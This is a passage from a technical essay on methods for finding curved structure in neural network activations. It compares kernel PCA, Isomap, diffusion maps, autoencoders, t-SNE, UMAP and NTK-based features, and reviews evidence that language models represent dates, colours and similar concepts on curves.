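Schölkopf and colleagues tested how useful such coordinates are for classifying 256-pixel images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. They computed the kernel matrix from 3,000 training images, using $(x\cdot y)^q$ with degrees $q$ from one to seven, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting components. On 2,007 test images, the error rate with 32 components was 9.6% for linear PCA and 8.1% for kernel PCA of degree three. Linear PCA never got below 8.6% with any number of components they tried, including all 256.

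The lowest error, 4.0%, came with 2,048 components of degree five, which did not compress the images because it used eight times as many components as there were pixels. With 32 components, degree seven had an error of 10.8%, worse than linear PCA. A higher degree adds many more products of pixel values, and the products that vary most do not necessarily distinguish the digits.

These were raw pixels. A trained network has usually already rearranged its later activations so that a linear final layer can separate the classes. I therefore expect less room for improvement in those activations.

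### Distances along the data

Isomap builds its kernel from the sample, whereas the kernels discussed so far are fixed formulas. Tenenbaum (1997), in *Mapping a Manifold of Perceptual Observations*, proposed looking for a flat map that preserves distances measured along the surface on which the data lie. Ghojogh and colleagues compare these distances to the distance from Toronto to Athens, which people normally measure over the Earth's surface rather than through its interior.

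Isomap links each activation to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with each link as long as the straight-line distance between its endpoints. It then finds the shortest path through these links between every pair of points. Let $D$ be the matrix of squared path lengths. Centring $D$ by rows and columns, as in kernel PCA, and multiplying by $-\tfrac12$ gives a matrix that serves as $\tilde K$. The coordinates are again its top eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Using straight-line distances instead of path lengths would give the ordinary centred inner products, and hence linear PCA.

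If a quarter of the circle is removed, Isomap can describe the remaining arc with one coordinate, while linear PCA still needs two. The path length between two points on the arc is the difference between their positions along it, so Isomap finds essentially one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding coordinate is the position along the arc.

On the whole circle, Isomap does no better than the kernels. With a large number of evenly spaced points, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ have eigenvalue 1, and the next two pairs have −0.25 and 0.11. The negative eigenvalues can't be variances. They mean that no set of points in a flat space, of any dimension, has straight-line distances equal to these path lengths.

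Isomap is also sensitive to $k$. If $k$ is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces. If it is too large, a link may cross the gap in the arc, and one such link shortens many paths at once. Raval and colleagues prefer kernel PCA partly for this reason. They argue that neighbourhoods are hard to define among high-dimensional points without an enormous sample.

Diffusion maps reduce the damage from a single bad link by taking all paths into account. Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, describe the construction. Compute the Gaussian kernel between all pairs of points and divide each row by its sum. Row $i$ of the resulting matrix $P$ contains the probabilities of stepping from point $i$ to each of the others in a random walk, and $P^t$ contains the probabilities after $t$ steps. If $\psi_j$ is an eigenvector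 of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, the diffusion map gives point $i$ the coordinates

$$\big(\lambda_1^t\,\psi_1(i),\ \lambda_2^t\,\psi_2(i),\ \dots,\ \lambda_p^t\,\psi_p(i)\big),$$

leaving out the eigenvector that is the same for every point. Two activations are close on the map if walks that start from them tend to end up in the same places.

The number of steps controls the level of detail. On the circle with $\sigma = 1$, the leading coordinates are again $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. The coordinates $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ are 24% as large as the leading pair after one step and 1.4% as large after three. On the open arc with a small width, the leading coordinate changes steadily from one end to the other and so orders the points. The next coordinate is a function of the leading one, so it adds no information, although its eigenvalue may be nearly as large.

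Random walks spend more time where the sample is dense, so the map reflects how often each kind of input was sampled as well as the shape of the data. A common correction divides the kernel values by an estimate of the local density before normalising the rows.

To compare whole networks, Abel and colleagues passed the same test images through 200 networks and computed a diffusion matrix for each from its hidden-layer activations. Each matrix has a row and a column for every image, so layers of different widths can be compared. On a map of the 200 networks trained on handwritten digits, the distance between the ten most accurate was 8% of the average distance between networks, compared with 23% when the map used raw distances between activations. But all the networks started from the same initial weights, which probably made them more alike. The Gaussian width was also the same for every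 network, so doubling all of a network's activations would change its matrix even though their relative positions stayed the same.

### Nonlinear autoencoders

Like a sparse autoencoder, a nonlinear autoencoder learns a map in each direction, but its code is shorter than the activation and its decoder need not be linear. With an encoder $e$ that outputs $p$ numbers and a decoder $g$, training minimises

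$$\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i - g(e(x_i))\|^2.$$

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution spans the same subspace as PCA. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that making only the short middle layer nonlinear gains nothing, and that the network needs more layers for the decoder to trace a curve.

An autoencoder's error is measured in activation space, which makes it easier to interpret than kernel PCA's. A one-number code still can't represent the whole circle accurately. A continuous encoder must give some pair of opposite points the same code, and the decoder can return only one point for both. On a circle of radius 1, these points are 2 apart, so at least one reconstruction is off by the radius or more. With a finite sample, training can confine the large errors to a gap between two sample points, so they go unnoticed until a new activation falls in the gap.

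Schölkopf and colleagues list other drawbacks of the network. Training can get stuck in a poor solution that depends on the random starting weights, the network may overfit, and the user has to fix the number of components $p$ in advance. Kernel PCA solves a single eigenvalue problem, and the user can choose $p$ afterwards from the eigenvalues.

Raval and colleagues use kernel PCA for steering and an ensemble of variational autoencoders only to measure how curved a model's activations are. They train the ensemble on those activations, and each decoder outputs a spread as well as a mean. Where the decoders disagree, the method lengthens distances to reflect the uncertainty.

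### The cost of large samples

Linear PCA on activations of length 768 needs a covariance matrix with 768 rows and columns, however large the sample. For a sample of $n$ activations, kernel PCA needs a matrix with $n$ rows and columns, and a full eigendecomposition takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix takes 80 gigabytes for 100,000 activations and 8 terabytes for a million, which is one activation per token for only about ten novels. Isomap needs the same amount of memory to store its path lengths, plus time to compute them. Ghojogh and colleagues used 2,000 of the 60,000 training images in a standard set of handwritten digits to keep the eigenvalue problem tractable. Autoencoders train on small batches, so the computation for one pass through the data grows only in proportion to $n$.

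One remedy is to compute the kernel only against a set of $m$ *landmark* points. Put the landmarks first and divide the kernel matrix into blocks,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} A & B\\ B^\top & C\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} A & B\\ B^\top & B^\top A^{-1}B\end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$ compares landmarks with each other and $B$ compares them with the remaining points. The *Nyström approximation* fills in the large block $C$ from the other two. This works because a point's similarities to the landmarks largely determine where it can lie. With 2,000 landmarks and a million activations, the blocks $A$ and $B$ take about 16 gigabytes instead of 8 terabytes. De Silva and Tenenbaum, in *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, developed a cheaper variant of Isomap, and landmark Isomap in this style needs path lengths only to the landmarks.

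The approximation is exact if the kernel matrix has rank $m$ or less and the landmarks capture all of it. On the circle, the kernel $(x\cdot y+1)^2$ has rank five, so five distinct landmarks are enough for any number of points. The Gaussian kernel's rank has no such limit. Landmarks chosen at random may include no examples of a rare kind of text, and the approximation is then likely to be worst for that text.

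The other remedy, from Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, approximates the kernel space with a short explicit vector. It applies to kernels that depend only on the difference between two points. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is an average of cosines,

$$k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\cos\big(w\cdot(x-y)\big)\big],$$

where the entries of $w$ are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sigma$. Draw $D$ such vectors and replace each activation with the $2D$ numbers $\cos(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt{D}$ and $\sin(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt{D}$. The inner product of two of these new vectors is the average of $D$ sampled cosines, which is close to the kernel value. Linear PCA on the new vectors then approximates kernel PCA, with a matrix whose size depends on $D$ and not on $n$. The user can also discard the fitting points and keep only the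 random vectors, the mean and the components.

With $D = 5{,}000$, the standard error of each kernel value is at most 0.01. Errors this small can still matter. Lecture slides from Columbia University list results for a classification task with 522,000 points. Using 5,000 random features gave an error rate of 11.6% after 71 minutes, while an exact kernel classifier reached 2.2% after 44 hours.

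## The case that a compressed map describes only its sample

Kernel PCA has a formula that gives coordinates to any activation, even one outside the sample. The standard forms of t-SNE and UMAP have no such formula, although parametric variants learn one. Both methods are *neighbour embeddings*, which place the sample on a plane so that near neighbours stay near. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, point out that each point's position depends on all the others at once, so the map is undefined between the sampled points. Sceptics conclude that such a picture describes only its sample, and may misrepresent even that. Some also object to any method that uses activations alone, including PCA, because activations reflect the structure of the inputs as well as that of the network.

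### What t-SNE and UMAP optimise

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps of t-SNE. For each activation $x_i$, the method turns the distances to all the others into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

The user picks a *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the method adjusts each point's width $\sigma_i$ to match it. Setting $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$ makes the similarities symmetric.

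Each activation also has a position $y_i$ on the plane. The similarity of two positions is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}},$$

which falls off more slowly with distance than a Gaussian does. The slower decay lets moderately distant points spread out, because a plane has too little room for all the neighbours that a point can have in hundreds of dimensions. Starting from some initial layout, t-SNE then moves the positions downhill on

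$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

until it reaches a local minimum. The sum is large when similar activations land far apart.

UMAP begins by linking each activation to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The nearest gets a weight of 1, and the weights of the others decay with their extra distance. After combining the two directions of each link into a single weight $v_{ij}$, UMAP minimises

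$$-\sum_{i<j}\big[v_{ij}\log w_{ij} + (1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\big],$$

where $w_{ij}$ is a similarity on the plane much like t-SNE's, but without the normalising sum. The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart.

### Cluster sizes and the gaps between them

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map is a poor measure of its size in activation space. Suppose the activations form two distant clusters, one an exact copy of the other enlarged ten times. The widths $\sigma_i$ are ten times as large in the larger cluster, so the similarities within the two clusters are identical and t-SNE can draw both clusters at the same size. A topic with very varied texts may therefore look as compact as one whose texts are nearly the same.

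The gaps are just as hard to interpret, because moving a distant cluster twice as far away barely changes what t-SNE minimises. The exponential in the formula is about $2\times10^{-22}$ for two points ten widths apart and about $10^{-87}$ at twenty widths, both of which are effectively zero.

A t-SNE map may not show even how strongly the data are clustered. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance between different points multiplies every exponential by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, so t-SNE gives the same map.

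For example, suppose points in two clusters are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. The *silhouette score* measures separation by taking a point's average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracting its average distance to its own, and dividing by the larger of the two. Here it is 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, and the score drops to 0.04. The clusters are now barely separated, but the map still shows them as clearly as before.

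### False clusters and missing outliers

Bergam and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that a t-SNE map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that any two t-SNE maps with the same number of points can come from two data sets whose squared distances differ by less than 1%. In such data sets, all points are nearly the same distance apart. The proofs don't show how often this is nearly true of real activations, though it is for many high-dimensional data sets.

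Their experiments include 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, represented by vectors of length 1,024 from RoBERTa, an older language model. Adding 220 points designed to disrupt the t-SNE map halved its silhouette score, a measure of how well clusters are separated. Adding 1,100 outliers left the topic clusters intact. The second result matters more for distribution shift, because new inputs may well be outliers relative to the old ones, and t-SNE can place them in the existing map with no visible sign that they are outliers.

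t-SNE limits how isolated a single point can look. Bergam and colleagues prove that, on a map of many points, the gap between one point and the rest can be at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however extreme the point is in the data. In practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2. On a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 cases of fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent cases with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart.

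Adding a single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one at the overall mean. In that many dimensions, the sample points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the mean, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of them. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained visible in the PCA plot. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, though several could still change the shape of its clusters.

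Ordinary points have much less influence. Liu and colleagues compared t-SNE maps before and after deleting one point from each of four data sets, with samples of 1,000 to 5,000 points. On average, the maps changed by 3% to 7% of their overall size. The collapse that Bergam and colleagues produced therefore requires a point in an unusual place, and an analyst might never encounter one unless an adversary added it.

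t-SNE can exaggerate clusters even without an adversary. Liu and colleagues used it to map the activations of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on photographs from ten classes. For some ambiguous photographs, the classifier divided its probability among several classes, but t-SNE placed them in well-separated clusters, which hid the classifier's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that as an input moves steadily from one cluster towards another, its best position on the map can suddenly jump across the gap. PCA cannot produce such a jump, because its projection never increases the distance between two activations.

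### Starting positions and settings

Liu and colleagues also drew 500 points from two overlapping clusters in a plane and ran t-SNE at perplexities of 5 and 50. The maps separated the clusters too sharply and, at perplexity 5, broke them into fragments that did not exist in the data. The exaggeration parameter multiplies the attraction between points. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), small values give more distinct clusters and preserve more of each point's nearest neighbours, while larger values emphasise connections between clusters. An analyst can therefore change how separate the groups look without changing the data.

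The starting layout matters because the optimisation stops at a local minimum. If the points of a circle start in random positions, they can end up as a tangled loop. Kobak and Linderman argued in 2021 that a good starting layout is critical for global structure in both t-SNE and UMAP. Maps also vary by chance, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two UMAP maps of the same data that have different artefacts, although both use the default 15 neighbours. Fixing the random seed makes a map reproducible but does not remove its artefacts.

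Experts have long warned against interpreting the distances between clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers often do so anyway in published work.

The strongest defence of these maps comes from biology, where researchers use them to sort cells into types. Chari and Pachter criticised this practice in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), partly because paths of cell development drawn on a map changed with the number of neighbours chosen. A reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reports that when cells are grouped by known type, t-SNE and UMAP have silhouette scores more than 0.3 higher than two-dimensional PCA and much higher than the original high-dimensional data. The reply takes this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor thing to preserve. But the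 cell-type labels came from clustering, so the score partly measures agreement with another algorithm.

Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE cancels that amount. Both sides may be describing this effect. It is an advantage if the rest of the activation really is noise, but in a language model the rest may be thousands of other features.

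### Structure of the data and structure of the model

Keeping more dimensions can avoid the distortions of a two-dimensional map, but it does not answer the objection in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The essay distinguishes *features of the activations*, which give the shortest description of a layer's activations, from *features of the model*, which the network's computation actually uses. The network's workings therefore look simplest when described in terms of features of the model.

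Activations are functions of the inputs, so regularities in the inputs can survive in the activations even if no later layer uses them. A method that is given only one layer's activations cannot distinguish the regularities that later layers use from the rest. It is therefore likely to return features of the activations, and the researcher cannot tell which of them are also features of the model.

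In the essay's simplest example, a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but it treats them as unrelated. This case is worse for nonlinear methods than for PCA, because Isomap could return the position along the curve, which the network never uses, while PCA would return the two inputs or a rotation of them. If a distribution shift moves inputs off the curve, position along it loses its meaning, although the network still computes the same function.

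Another example has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately, but a sparse autoencoder with four latents will assign one to each kind of object, because then only one latent is active at a time. With separate latents for colours and shapes, two would be active.

PCA can give the right answer here. If colour moves the activation by $\pm c$ along one axis and shape moves it by $\pm s$ along a perpendicular one, the four kinds of object form the corners of a rectangle. If they are also equally common and $c$ differs from $s$, the two principal components are exactly colour and shape. Kernel PCA with $(x\cdot y)^2$ does worse than either method. The squares of the two coordinates are the same at every corner, so the only component is their product, which groups blue squares with red circles. All three methods would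 return the same features even if later layers read the four kinds of object separately. PCA therefore succeeds only when its assumptions match the model, which cannot be confirmed from the activations alone.

The essay's most technical example is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, and according to the essay, PCA or a sparse autoencoder would probably miss that direction. A version with four neurons is small enough to check by hand when $x$ is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The neurons compute $\max(x,0)$, $\max(-x,0)$, $\max(x-1,0)$ and $\max(-x-1,0)$, and adding them with weights 1, 1, 2 and 2 gives exactly $x^2$ for these values.

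The leading principal component of these activations accounts for 73% of the variance and is uncorrelated with $x^2$. The second accounts for 24% and has a correlation of 0.99 with $x^2$. The second component therefore nearly matches the feature the model uses, but PCA ranks it below one the model does not use. The essay's general claim holds up better in this test than its claim about PCA. The essay predicts more trouble in large layers, where thousands of such circuits may overlap, but its only illustration is a hypothetical layer.

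There is also some evidence from real models. The essay reports in a footnote that a sparse autoencoder's features depend heavily on its training data. Peng and colleagues found the same when they fitted autoencoders to different collections of text, although some of the mismatch between their features may come from the random seed.

### Gradients and interventions

Information from later layers can resolve some of these cases. In the four-neuron example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is (1, 1, 2, 2) for every input, which is the direction the next layer uses. A commenter on the essay recovered the direction for the $x^2$ example in the same way. The essay recommends using gradients, weights or several layers at once, but expresses doubt that any current method handles all its examples.

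A researcher can also find a feature in a model's activations and then change it. If the output changes as expected, the model probably uses the feature. The subspaces that Tiblias and colleagues found for dates pass a version of this test.

Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that replacing the contents of a subspace can have the expected effect by activating a normally dormant pathway, in which case the intervention creates the behaviour it seems to explain. Tiblias and colleagues repeated their intervention on random subspaces, which helps but doesn't rule this out.

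Other commenters argued that a feature can be useful even if the model divides things up differently. A "red square" latent can show whether a layer contains information about red squares, however later layers use it. The essay's defenders agreed that theirs "is not a knockdown argument" and said the title includes "may" for that reason. The argument is strong against treating a compressed coordinate as part of the model's computation without further tests, but much weaker against using one to suggest what to test.

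### Maps for exploration

A researcher exploring a sample doesn't need a rule for placing new points if the sample already contains everything they want to see. In an early example, *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) mapped how a network's hidden units changed during training. Once training is over, there are no new units or training steps to place.

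Their method builds on PHATE, which begins with the matrix $P^t$ of random-walk probabilities from a diffusion map, computed with a kernel whose width adapts to the local density. It then measures the distance between points $i$ and $j$ as

$$\|\log P^t_i - \log P^t_j\|,$$

where $P^t_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix. The logarithm makes small probabilities count. If a walk reaches some remote point with probability 0.001 from one start and 0.000001 from another, the probabilities differ by only 0.001, but their logarithms differ by 6.9. PHATE finally looks for positions on the plane whose distances match these as closely as possible. Distances between remote groups therefore influence the map, as they hardly do in t-SNE.

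Mapping to two dimensions remains a severe restriction. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that any method with a fixed, small number of output dimensions, including PHATE, misrepresents the neighbourhoods in almost all data sets.

In *M-PHATE*, the version of PHATE for visualizing training, each dot is one hidden unit at one epoch (one pass through the training data). A network with three layers of 64 units, trained on handwritten digits for 300 epochs, gives 57,600 dots. Gigante and colleagues described each dot by the unit's activations on a fixed set of images, rescaled to mean zero and variance one. The kernel compares each unit with other units at the same epoch and with itself at other epochs, and all other entries are zero.

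On the resulting map, how fast the units moved had a correlation of 0.81 with how fast the network's validation loss changed, compared with 0.33 for t-SNE with the same kernel. Some of the order in time is built in, because the kernel links each unit to itself across epochs. The map was also poor at showing which units were alike. On average, 26% of a unit's ten nearest neighbours at the same epoch were still among its ten nearest on the map, compared with 13% for t-SNE with the same kernel.

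Gigante and colleagues then trained networks on a sequence of tasks. The worst performers tended to reorganise abruptly whenever the task changed, which suggests a cause for their forgetting that other experiments could test. In *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) extended the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. They compared patterns on their maps with the results of linear probes and of removing individual time steps. Even these maps depend on the chosen inputs, since other images would give every unit different activations.

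### A kernel built from the model

Kernel methods can also use the network's computation directly. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, looks for features with the *empirical neural tangent kernel*,

$$K_{ij}(x,x') = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial W_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f_j(x')}{\partial W_\mu},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are inputs to the network, $f_i$ is its $i$-th output and the sum runs over its weights $W_\mu$. Each derivative measures how much a small change in one weight would alter an output. Two inputs count as similar if the same changes in the weights would affect the outputs for both in the same way. In a linear network with a single output, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the derivatives are just the entries of $x$. The kernel is then the ordinary inner product, and its eigenvectors give PCA without centring.

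For a fully connected layer in a deeper network, the kernel is the product of two inner products, one between the activations entering the layer and one between the gradients coming back from the outputs. The gradients carry information about what later layers use, which PCA on activations lacks. Because the kernel also depends on the activations, structure in the data can still affect the result.

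In Lin's experiment on a small network that learns to add numbers modulo 29, the kernel's largest eigenvalues form two blocks of 56. The eigenvectors in the leading block match waves in each of the two input numbers. They do so before training begins, so this structure comes from the data and the architecture rather than from training. The eigenvectors in the other block match waves in the sum of the numbers, weakly at first and more strongly as the network learns to add. Comparing a kernel before and after training could therefore help to separate learned structure from structure that was already there.

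Lin also applied the kernel to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using 1,024 excerpts from simple children's stories, each 64 tokens long. The labels described the grammar of the word the model predicted next, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. In each of the 18 layers, Lin computed the kernel's top 25 directions and the activations' top 25 principal components. She used half the excerpts to choose the best direction for each of 14 grammatical features and tested it on the other half. The score is the chance that a direction ranks a random excerpt with the feature above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

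The kernel scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 features, including nouns (0.99 against 0.96) and plurals (0.80 against 0.72). PCA scored higher on the third person (0.86 against 0.84). The kernel's average advantage was 0.03, which is modest for a test on about 500 excerpts. The comparison may also favour the kernel, since its gradients come from the model's predictions and the labels describe them. Lin notes that the results are only correlations, because she did not test whether changing the model along one of these directions would change its output.

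## Whether activations are curved enough to need a nonlinear method

Kernel methods take more computation than PCA, which is worthwhile only if activations curve in ways that a low-dimensional flat subspace cannot capture. Papers on curved representations often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a set of activations is curved, meaning that its embedding dimension exceeds its intrinsic dimension. The second is that no low-dimensional flat subspace contains the set, so PCA needs many components to describe it. The third is that the model's output depends on where along the curve an activation lies.

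A circle is curved but fits in a plane, so PCA needs two coordinates to describe it and a nonlinear method could use one, the angle. The difference can be much larger for other curves. Suppose an activation consists of the 20 numbers $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$ for $k = 1, \dots, 10$. If $\theta$ is evenly spread between 0 and $2\pi$, the variance is equal in all 20 directions, so keeping ten principal components loses half of it. A nonlinear method could replace all 20 coordinates with $\theta$, which specifies every point. The shape of the activations doesn't show whether the model uses the curve, because later layers might ignore it.

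### Circles, arcs and bowls

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another. Tiblias and colleagues also credit them with finding that the models arrange the years of the twentieth century in a U.

A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, so the evidence for a weekday circle comes from the order of the days. Seven items can go around a circle in 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and only one matches the calendar. For twelve months there are about 20 million orders.

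Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for curved shapes in the activations of layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote templates that vary little except one concept, such as temperature or a person's age, and ran PCA on the activations. The plots show smooth curves and surfaces. Colours, for example, lie on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue runs in a circle and lightness also varies.

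These plots are good evidence of curvature, but PCA produced them, so they are no reason to abandon it. They also show activations from sentences in which almost everything except the day of the week stays the same, whereas in ordinary text many things vary at once. Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about the word "manifold" itself, calling it "partly convention" and "partly hope".

### Testing a proposed shape

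A shape on a PCA plot may be in the eye of the beholder. *Supervised multidimensional scaling*, the method with which Tiblias and colleagues found the circle of birthdays, turns each shape into a hypothesis with a measurable error. It starts from a label $y_i$ for each activation, such as a date's position in the year on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher then states how far apart any two labels should be. For a circle of radius one, this is the straight-line distance between two points on it,

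$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i-y_j|.$$

This puts 31 December next to 1 January, whereas the hypothesis of a straight line, $d = \delta$, puts them at opposite ends. The method looks for a matrix $W$ that projects the activations to three dimensions and minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2.$$

The score on held-out activations is the *stress*, which is the sum of squared differences between projected and hypothesised distances divided by the sum of squared hypothesised distances.

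Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, circles, semicircles and separate clusters, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A circle fitted dates best in all three families. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, though Tiblias and colleagues warn that the durations in their prompts were also logarithmically spaced. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map in each of three small models.

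Controls with shuffled labels suggest that the method doesn't simply impose the shape it is given. Durations and dates scored between 2.2 and 2.6 with their real labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones, measured by the negative logarithm of the stress (higher is better). The shapes scored so close together that Tiblias and colleagues had to resample their results 500 times to determine which clearly fit each task best. They suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once.

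The shape of the activations also depends on the question in the prompt. At the prompt's last token, the activations form a circle of dates when the question is who was born first, but clusters when the question is who was born in spring. A map fitted on one kind of question may therefore fit another badly, even when both concern the same dates.

A low stress is evidence of curvature, but it doesn't measure how many flat dimensions the activations occupy. The projection $W$ is linear and keeps only three dimensions, so it can discard whatever doesn't fit. For the rippling curve, $W$ could keep $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ and drop the other 18 coordinates, which would leave a perfect circle.

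### Using the subspace and using the curve

Tiblias and colleagues came closest to showing that a model uses these shapes when they added noise at the date token in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Noise in two dimensions of the subspace they had found lowered accuracy, whereas noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until it covered about 100 dimensions. Across the Llama models, which answered better than chance, lower stress also correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.51).

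This is strong evidence that the model uses the subspace, but weaker evidence about the curve, because random noise moves an activation both along the circle and off it. The noise would also harm a model that used two linear coordinates without treating the circle specially.

Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in steps from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. One would expect this whether the model uses the curve or only the plane that contains it, because the straight line between neighbouring days on a seven-day circle stays close to the circle, at least 90% of the radius from the centre.

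A sharper experiment would move activations by equal distances along the circle and across it. If the model uses the curve, moving along it should change the day, and moving across it should have little or no effect on the day. Comparisons of straight and curved steering come closer to this test, but their results also depend on how well the method reconstructs activations from compressed coordinates.

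### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curved set in two ways. Bhalla and colleagues say it *captures* the set if the same few latents represent every point, with strengths that vary smoothly along the curve, and *tiles* the set if different latents respond to different parts of the curve. If the dates of the year are tiled, a researcher who inspects latents one at a time may see a detector for early March and another for late March without noticing that the dates form a circle.

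They prove that an idealised encoder with low reconstruction error will capture the set if the set lies in a flat subspace of dimension $k$, exactly $k$ dictionary directions span that subspace, and every two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. This limit is one third for a circle ($k=2$) and one eleventh for a curve that needs six dimensions, so the condition becomes harder to meet as $k$ grows.

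Real encoders also require latents to be non-negative. Two latents can then represent only a wedge of the plane, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, each latent is active on two thirds of the circle. Rotating all three together gives an equally good code, so two training runs can learn different latents for the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability that Paulo and Belrose observed.

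To see when capture happens, Bhalla and colleagues mixed known curved sets in 128 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 512 latents. Capture worked best with about four latents active at a time. With fewer, the autoencoders split each set among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, many redundant latents responded to every point, which the paper calls *dilution*. They report that autoencoders trained on language models also show dilution, with a mixture of capture and tiling.

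Enough short, straight pieces can approximate any curve, so low reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder is not evidence that activations are flat. A concept spread over many latents may still lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. For example, an autoencoder may use many latents to cover a circle, which fits in a two-dimensional plane.

Researchers can try to group the latents that belong to the same set. Bhalla and colleagues did this by fitting a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. On the artificial data, its groups matched the original sets. Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss such sets.

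### Quadratic latents

Instead of reassembling a curve afterwards, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build curvature into each latent. A latent in their autoencoder is a quadratic function of the activation,

$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x,$$

and the autoencoder reconstructs the table $xx^\top$ of all products of two entries, rather than $x$ itself. These tables form the kernel space of $(x\cdot y)^2$, so the reconstruction error is a distance in that space, and an activation and its negative give identical results.

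The matrices $W_i$ come in three versions. An *atomic* latent squares the activation's coordinate along a single direction. A *composite* latent is a weighted sum of a few such squares, and a *quadratic* latent may combine any number of them. The composite latent $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, for instance, has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, so it can detect the circle but doesn't distinguish between points on it. To find where activations lie on the circle, Dooms and colleagues use the nonlinear latent to identify the flat subspace spanned by the directions it combines, then project the activations linearly onto that subspace, which shows the curve.

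*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) illustrates four latents. The first digits of years form an off-centre circle, and uses of the word "new" form a triangle. The other two latents, for negated verbs and for conjunctions, look linear.

In the 2026 paper, Dooms and colleagues trained all three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model. In every second layer, the quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic latents the highest. They interpret this as evidence that meaningful sets occupy far more flat dimensions than their intrinsic dimension requires. The ordering is weak evidence for that, because each version includes the previous one as a special case, so its lowest achievable error cannot be higher, whether or not the activations are curved.

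Dooms and colleagues also counted how many dimensions each latent needs. In layer 18, five dimensions account for most of the typical composite latent, and many latents need only one. The unconstrained quadratic latents nearly always need many. Composite latents need few dimensions in large part because training allowed only 0.1% of the weights that combine squares to be nonzero. They acknowledge that the low-dimensional structure appears only when the method requires it.

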